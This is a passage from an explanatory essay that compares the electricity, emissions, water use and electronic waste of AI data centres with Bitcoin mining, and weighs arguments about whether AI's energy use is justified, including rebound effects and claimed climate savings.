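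Whether other customers' bills go up depends mainly on whether the utility has spare capacity. A utility that has to build a power plant or new lines for a large customer may recover the cost by raising everyone's rates. One with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, which may allow it to lower rates. A mine that switches off when demand peaks should therefore raise bills less than a data centre of the same size that keeps running. Charging mines and data centres separate rates can protect households, provided those rates cover the full cost of the new equipment. Edwards reports that data centres have met opposition over their possible effect on bills, but this opposition is not evidence of how much bills have risen.

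### When a mine becomes an AI data centre

Few of the miners in Cambridge's new survey had used any of their power for AI. Many of the rest were exploring the idea, but Neumueller warned that "intent to look into it is not commitment to deploy". Ten percent had definitely ruled it out.

Converting a mining site for AI is expensive because the two kinds of site share little besides land and a grid connection. Mining machines can run in a basic shed and tolerate interruptions. AI servers need faster networks, better cooling and a more reliable power supply, and a mining site may lack fibre-optic cable or water. The owner also needs a tenant whose credit is good enough to finance the work. Miners named construction cost as the largest obstacle.

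Suppose a company converts a 100 MW cryptocurrency mine to AI computing, and the new servers also draw 100 MW. If the company scraps its mining machines and nobody replaces them, total power demand stays the same. If it sells them to a miner in Ethiopia or Paraguay who runs them, total demand rises by 100 MW.

In the long run, most of the AI load should add to mining's electricity use rather than replace it. Converting a mine to AI leaves the reward for each block unchanged, so other miners should eventually replace the lost machines, as they did after China banned mining.

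Conversion can reduce mining for longer if AI companies drive up the price of electricity. At late November's prices, miners' entire income would buy 198 TWh a year at 5 cents per kWh, but only 165 TWh at 6 cents. A low bitcoin price can also delay any replacement of the lost mining. In November 2026 many old machines couldn't earn enough to cover their electricity, so a buyer would have had little reason to run them. Conversions then may have replaced mining almost completely.

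The effect of converting a mine also depends on what the AI company would have done without it. If the company would have built a data centre elsewhere in the same year, the conversion changes only the location. But grid connections are scarce, and a site that already has one may let the company start years sooner. The conversion also replaces a customer of the local grid that could switch off at peak demand with one that would prefer not to.

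### Electronic waste and manufacturing

A Bitcoin mining chip can only calculate SHA-256 hashes. Once its electricity costs more than it earns, the owner can sell it to someone with cheaper power or discard it. An AI chip that is too slow to train the newest models can still run smaller ones or do scientific calculations, so it should stay useful for longer, though operators who are short of power may replace it early.

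Cambridge's survey implied that miners would retire machines supplying 11.1% of the network's hashrate by the end of 2024. The surveyed firms expected to repurpose or recycle 86.9% of this hardware, leaving about 2,300 tonnes of electronic waste. These figures imply that the retired machines weighed about 17,600 tonnes. The 2,300-tonne figure understates the waste, because the usual definition of electronic waste includes equipment sent for recycling, and a machine sold to another miner becomes waste a few years later.

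If operators replaced AI servers every four years, they would retire roughly 70,000 tonnes a year, four times the weight of hardware that miners retired in 2024. This estimate is based on the 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the chips account for about 12 GW of this, equivalent to some 17 million H100s at 700 W each. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, which gives a total of about 280,000 tonnes. Most of these servers are new, so the waste is still to come, and reuse could postpone much of it. The estimate leaves out cooling equipment and batteries.

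Embodied emissions, those from making the equipment, appear to be small for both. At the earlier figure of 3,700 kg of CO2 equivalent for an eight-chip server, making 17 million chips and their servers would emit about 8 million tonnes. Spread over four years, this is 2 million tonnes a year, or about 3% of the emissions from AI's electricity in 2025. The true share is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out the buildings and uses a figure for an older generation of chip. De Vries-Gao cites a share of 23% for information technology in general and says it is lower for data centres because they use so much electricity.

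With 21.7 GW, miners could run about 6.6 million machines of 3.3 kW each. If each machine lasted five years and making it emitted as much as making an AI chip and its share of the server, manufacturing would emit about 0.6 million tonnes a year, just over 1% of Bitcoin's total emissions.

Researchers have to estimate the environmental footprint of AI models partly because AI papers rarely report it. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* notes that most give only chip-hours, operation counts or model size. Hardware manufacturing will account for a larger share of emissions as electricity becomes cleaner.

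### Water for cooling and for power plants

Data centres consume water directly when it evaporates in their cooling systems, and indirectly when power plants use it to generate the centres' electricity. De Vries-Gao estimates that AI's total water footprint in 2025 was between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres, using the same low and high figures for power demand as in the carbon estimate. For comparison, people drink about 446 billion litres of bottled water a year.

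About 90% of the estimated water use is indirect, with power plants accounting for 3.4 litres per kilowatt-hour and data-centre cooling for about 0.4. The power-plant figure comes from Apple, Google and Meta sites in the United States, while the IEA's global estimate implies about 1 litre per kilowatt-hour. Using the IEA's figure would cut AI's estimated total by more than half.

A few places strongly affect the higher figure. The three companies' sites in Oregon used 9% of the electricity in the sample but accounted for 30% of the indirect water. The likely reason is hydropower, which emits little carbon but relies on reservoirs that lose water to evaporation. The grid water figure for Meta's site in Prineville, Oregon, is 11.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.68 for its site in Fort Worth, Texas. The Texas grid also has a lower carbon intensity in this data, at 310 g/kWh compared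 with 370 for the Oregon site.

If Bitcoin's 190 TWh came from plants that used 3.4 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, mining would consume about 650 billion litres a year before any cooling. AI would consume about 720 billion litres for the same electricity, or 10% more. The comparison is rough because mines and data centres are on different grids. Mining could easily have the larger footprint, because hydropower is now its biggest source of electricity.

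Local harm also depends on how scarce the water is, which the total number of litres doesn't measure. The Environmental Change Institute at Oxford describes research that recommends building AI servers in Texas, Nebraska, Montana and South Dakota, where renewable energy is plentiful and water is under less pressure. Microsoft has introduced a data-centre design for AI that uses no water for cooling. This could help a dry town a great deal, but on de Vries-Gao's figures it would cut AI's water footprint by only about a tenth, and by less if the new cooling system needed more electricity.

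## Whether the comparison shows that AI's energy use is justified

AI now uses more electricity than Bitcoin mining, so anyone who considers AI's use justified and Bitcoin's wasteful needs a reason other than total consumption. Defenders of AI usually point to the reuse of trained models, the small amount of energy one model or query uses, improving efficiency, or the emissions AI might prevent elsewhere. Some critics reply that companies training rival models compete much as miners do.

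### A reusable product against a continuing service

The reuse argument is that AI's energy is better spent than mining's because it leaves something reusable behind. A trained model can serve people for months or years, while miners can't use their old guesses for anything else.

The argument about reuse applies to training, which probably accounts for about a third of AI's electricity. Most of the rest goes to inference, and an answer to one person's question is usually as hard to reuse as a hash. Judged by reuse, much of AI's electricity use is no more justified than Bitcoin's.

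Bitcoin's defenders also deny that energy has to leave a product behind, because they see mining as a continuing service, like a night watchman's. In *Re: Bitcoin minting is thermodynamically perverse*, a 2010 forum post, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor Satoshi Nakamoto compared it to gold mining, where the cost of producing more gold tends to stay near the price of gold. Satoshi agreed that gold mining was a waste, but a much smaller one than doing without gold as a means of exchange, and concluded by the same reasoning that "not having Bitcoin would be the net waste".

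Whether that is true depends on what Bitcoin is worth, and energy figures give only part of the cost. At late November's prices, miners earn about $9.9 billion a year, which is roughly what mining costs in the long run. At a social cost of $105 per tonne, their 48 million tonnes of CO2 add about $5 billion. To justify those costs, Bitcoin would have to provide benefits of around $15 billion a year. AI's estimated 61 million tonnes in 2025 cost $6.4 billion at the same rate, not counting electricity, chips or buildings.

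People disagree far more about the benefits. Some see Bitcoin as a way to keep savings out of a government's reach, while others see it mainly as a vehicle for speculation. A chatbot can tutor a student or fill a website with spam. The price customers pay is some evidence of value, but people may buy bitcoins only because they expect to resell them for more, and the price of a chatbot subscription doesn't reflect any harm to others.

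Energy figures are more useful for comparing two ways of providing the same service. Ethereum cut its electricity use by more than 99.9% when it switched to proof of stake, and it still processes payments. A critic can therefore accept that a digital currency is worth $15 billion a year but call most of Bitcoin's electricity use unnecessary. Bitcoin's defenders have to argue that proof of stake provides a different and less independent kind of security. Similarly, if a small AI model sorts reviews as well as a large one, the large model's extra electricity is wasted, even if the sorting is useful.

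### From one model to a whole sector

Training Grok 4 took about as much electricity as 14 hours of Bitcoin mining, but that compares one model's training with the whole Bitcoin network, so it doesn't show that AI's footprint is small. Comparing one mining machine with all AI data centres would likewise make Bitcoin look harmless. A 3.3 kW machine uses about 29 MWh a year, less than a five-millionth of what AI data centres used in 2025.

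A more careful version of the argument treats training as manufacturing. In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, Andy Masley objects to comparing the emissions from training a model that hundreds of millions of people use with those from one person's flights or car. Dividing a high estimate of GPT-4's training emissions, 15,000 tonnes of CO2, by 100 to 200 million weekly users gives 75 to 150 grams each, about the emissions from making a CD. For a more recent model, Masley divides 80,000 tonnes by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and gets 89 grams.

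Per-user figures are a fair way to judge a popular model. They work less well for Grok 4, because Masley's figure of 171 grams per user assumes it has as many users as ChatGPT. With 50 million users, the same 154,000 tonnes would come to about 3 kg per user.

A per-user figure also doesn't account for how many models companies train or how much electricity they use when run. AI's emissions in 2025 equaled those of about 760 training runs at Masley's figure of 80,000 tonnes each. Masley expects training as a whole to become a significant fraction of American electricity use, and doesn't claim that the sector is small because a single run is.

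The whole AI sector uses a small share of the world's electricity, but anyone who defends that share as negligible has to say the same about Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin uses about 0.6% of the world's electricity, and Our World in Data estimates that AI used about 0.5% in 2025. The IEA's *AI and climate change* attributes a similar share of the CO2 from burning fuel to data centres of all kinds, rising to 1% by 2030 in its central scenario and 1.4% in its fastest-growing one. Data centres are among the few sectors whose emissions the agency expects to rise over the decade.

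### Whether one more query matters

Masley is better known for arguing that people shouldn't feel guilty about using chatbots. *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* puts the emissions of an average prompt at 0.28 grams of CO2, including a share of training and chip manufacturing. The average American causes about 150,000 times as much in a day. Hannah Ritchie agrees in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, on the site Sustainability by Numbers. Even at an older figure of 3 grams per query, which is probably much too high, ten queries a day would add 11 kg a year to a British person's annual footprint of about 7 tonnes.

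Masley argues in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad for the environment* that adding people together doesn't increase chatbots' *share* of emissions. If chatbots cause a 100,000th of each person's emissions, they cause about a 100,000th of everyone's. This answers the usual objection that small amounts add up. One of Ritchie's readers, for example, compares chatbots with fast fashion, where each purchase does little harm but millions of purchases do a lot. The arithmetic supports Masley's argument for ordinary prompts. If all 8 billion people sent ten prompts a day at 0.3 Wh each, they would use about 9 TWh a year, or 6% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

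The same reader points out that using AI signals demand, which encourages companies to build more AI. This is harder to dismiss, because a company can invest a customer's subscription fees in new data centres, and that may matter more than the electricity used for the customer's own prompts. Nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Ritchie's and Masley's claims are about personal chatbot use, not total demand. Ritchie says that AI's total energy demand is a problem, and that ordinary chatbot queries are a relatively small part of it. A town deciding whether to approve a data centre therefore learns very little from the energy used by one prompt, and the data centre's size is also little help to someone deciding whether to send a prompt. The low energy use of one prompt isn't an argument for AI over Bitcoin either, because one more Bitcoin payment also adds almost nothing to energy use.

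Two of Masley's supporting points are weaker. One is that chatbots often reduce emissions, because a person reading answers isn't driving or shopping. That depends on what people would otherwise have done, and on what they do with any time the chatbot saves them. The other is that people can use chatbots only as fast as they can read. Masley calculates that reading the answers to 1,000 prompts would take six and a half hours, and that the prompts would raise a person's emissions by about 1%. But six reasoning-agent tasks at 50 Wh each use as much electricity as those 1,000 prompts, and the user can do something else while they run.

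### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue against relying on efficiency alone to control AI's total electricity use, even if each answer takes less electricity every year. They draw on William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because steam power became cheaper and was put to more uses.

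Economists call this a rebound effect. A *direct* rebound happens when a product becomes cheaper and people use more of it. Luccioni and colleagues give the example of Nvidia, which shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the chips and data centres had become more efficient. An *indirect* rebound increases the use of something else. For instance, Apple released AI features that ran only on its latest iPhones, which gave people a reason to replace phones that still worked.

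These examples fit the theory but don't prove it. Nvidia might have sold just as many chips for other reasons, such as the success of ChatGPT. To find out how much of the growth is a rebound, one needs the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If price falls in line with the energy needed per answer, then

new total energy ÷ old total energy = (new energy per answer ÷ old energy per answer)^(1 − elasticity)

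If the elasticity is 1, extra use exactly cancels the energy saved by greater efficiency. If it is below 1, total energy use falls, but by less than the efficiency gain. If it is above 1, total energy use rises, as Jevons found with coal.

Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, collected three estimates for rented cloud computing. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity for language models themselves. The last column applies the formula to a tenfold efficiency gain:

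| Market | Elasticity | Total energy after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | Up by 58% |
| Cloud computing, recent study | 0.63 to 0.94 | Down by 13% to 57% |
| Cloud computing, another recent study | About 0.5 | Down by 68% |
| Language models, 2025 | Just above 1 | Slightly up |

Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is limited scope for a Jevons effect, but an elasticity just above 1 still means that efficiency saves no electricity. Their estimate is preliminary and short-run, and customers may respond more strongly once they have had time to build products around cheap AI.

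Bitcoin mining in effect has an elasticity of 1, because miners' total income stays the same when their machines become more efficient. On this estimate, the use of language models responds to efficiency gains in much the same way, although nothing requires this.

The size of the rebound also depends on the kind of efficiency gain. Electricity accounts for only about 7% of the cost of renting an AI chip, so a chip that used half as much electricity would make answers 3–4% cheaper. At an elasticity of 1.1, demand would rise by about 4%, and almost all of the electricity saving would remain. The large rebounds come from improvements that also save chip time, such as better software and smaller models, because those cut the price much further.

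The IEA finds that the energy needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If the fall in energy per task explained all of that growth, the elasticity of demand with respect to energy per task would be about 1.2. It can't explain all of it, because the largest model providers also reported three times as many active users and AI took on new kinds of work. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that developers would apply even a thousandfold improvement in software to deeper reasoning and wider use. That is a guess, but it matches what developers have done so far.

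The best evidence on the other side comes from the 2010s. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, summarises a study in *Science* which found that data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more. Over the same period their computing work, measured by the number of virtual machines they ran, grew 6.5-fold. Energy use per virtual machine fell by about 20% a year because servers became more efficient and operators fitted more work onto each one.

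Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge this case, and that earlier alarms about computing's energy use proved wrong, but reply that AI won't necessarily follow the same path. The IEA's figures support some caution, because they show total electricity use rising much faster than in the 2010s even though AI's energy per task is falling far faster than anything did then. Efficiency kept up with demand in that decade partly because demand grew by only about 26% a year.

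Hull and Sattath apply the same reasoning to mining that does useful work. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on computing, miners receive $25 billion a year in rewards, and all of this money buys electricity. If all miners switch from hashing to useful computing, their rewards subsidise its price. Suppose also that demand rises in a straight line as the price falls, with an elasticity of 3 at the starting price. The price then drops by a sixth, customers buy 50% more computing, and annual spending on electricity rises from $125 billion to $150 billion.

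When mining rewards are small compared with the computing market, replacing mining with useful computation increases electricity use if the price elasticity of demand for computing is above about 1. If the elasticity is 0.5 and rewards are a tenth the size of the market, the switch would save only about half of the electricity that mining had used. Making the computation useful is therefore a much less reliable way to save energy than eliminating it, as Ethereum did.

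### AI development as a race

Critics can accept that a trained model is useful and still object that many companies are training similar ones. Each company spends more because its rivals do, and if they all double their spending, none gains an advantage over the others. Miners are in the same position when they all buy more machines.

Some evidence supports the likeness. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading models change frequently and that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same ability. A company that stops training can therefore expect to lose its lead quickly. Luccioni and colleagues warn that national rivalry over chips can also lead countries to replicate one another's training infrastructure, and that export restrictions can leave some of them using less efficient hardware.

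Bitcoin's difficulty rule cancels the effect of extra machines, and AI has no such rule. If every AI company doubled its computing power, they could all train better models, or train the same models in half the time. A company that finds a way to train a model with half the electricity can keep the saving.

A company whose AI model comes second can still sell it, whereas a miner who comes second earns nothing from the electricity used. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model dominates across all uses, so the runner-up in one task may be the best choice for another.

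Duplicated work also makes Bitcoin more secure. When ten companies train similar models, the duplication itself doesn't make any of the models more capable, although competition may push the companies to improve quality and lower prices. In principle they could share one training run and give customers much the same service, but competition law and mutual distrust make that unlikely.

The AI race is harder to contain than mining in one respect, because AI companies can spend more than they earn for as long as investors expect a large enough return, while miners can't do so for long. According to the IEA, the capital expenditure of the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, was on course to rise by another 75% in 2026, and had become too large for them to fund entirely by themselves. AI's electricity use therefore depends partly on investor sentiment, as Bitcoin's does.

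### Whether AI will save more emissions than it causes

The most ambitious defence is that AI will offset its emissions by reducing those elsewhere in the economy. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut CO2 emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That would be four times the emissions of all data centres in its central scenario and three times those in its fastest-growth scenario. It would also be about 5% of energy-related emissions, as Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports, far less than the cut needed to address climate change.

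The savings would come from many modest improvements. For example, better control can cut the energy used for heating and cooling buildings by around 10%, and better routes and driving can save 5–10% in transport. AI can also help find methane leaks sooner.

However, the IEA sees "currently no momentum" that would ensure such wide adoption, and warns that without the right conditions the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. Companies often lack the data, equipment or skilled staff. Rebound effects could also cancel the savings, for instance if self-driving cars drew people away from public transport.

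The agency's 2026 report estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, but also that faster economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but they are close enough that growth could cancel out the savings. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) makes the more general point that growth can cancel out savings from efficiency.

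AI can also increase emissions directly by making fossil fuels cheaper to find and extract. Luccioni and colleagues cite a deal in which Microsoft's AI was to help Exxon Mobil produce an extra 50,000 barrels of oil a day. Burning that much oil would emit roughly 8 million tonnes of CO2 a year, about an eighth of the estimated emissions from all of AI's electricity use in 2025. The net increase would be smaller if other producers pumped less in response. The IEA's figure of 1,400 million tonnes includes only reductions in emissions, not increases like this.

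Other claims of climate benefits often have little evidence to support them. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, Joshi (2026) examined 154 such claims from the IEA, Microsoft, Google and a group of academics. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Google had often repeated that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030, a figure Joshi traced to a consulting firm's blog post about its experience with clients. Even the IEA supported a claim about halving construction waste by citing a company website that offered no evidence.

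Joshi also found that 97% of the claims concerned "traditional" AI, such as forecasting and image recognition, rather than chatbots for the general public. Most of AI's growing electricity demand comes from generative AI, so a company can't fairly use the benefits of a leak detector to justify the electricity a chatbot uses. The climate researcher David Rolnick, whom Joshi quotes, says we can have traditional AI without generative AI.

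The 97% figure should be treated with some caution, because Joshi counted specialised generative models as traditional, including a chatbot trained only on climate reports. The study also counts claims rather than tonnes of emissions saved, and one well-supported claim could represent a larger saving than many weak ones. The study is good evidence that companies have exaggerated the savings, but it does not show that the savings are impossible.

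Even real emissions savings may come too late to undo the harm. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call the emissions that build up in the meantime a "carbon debt". Suppose AI emits 60 million tonnes a year for ten years and then saves a net 200 million tonnes a year. The totals balance after 13 years, but by then the earlier emissions will have warmed the planet, and some of the resulting damage, such as melted ice, will last for centuries.
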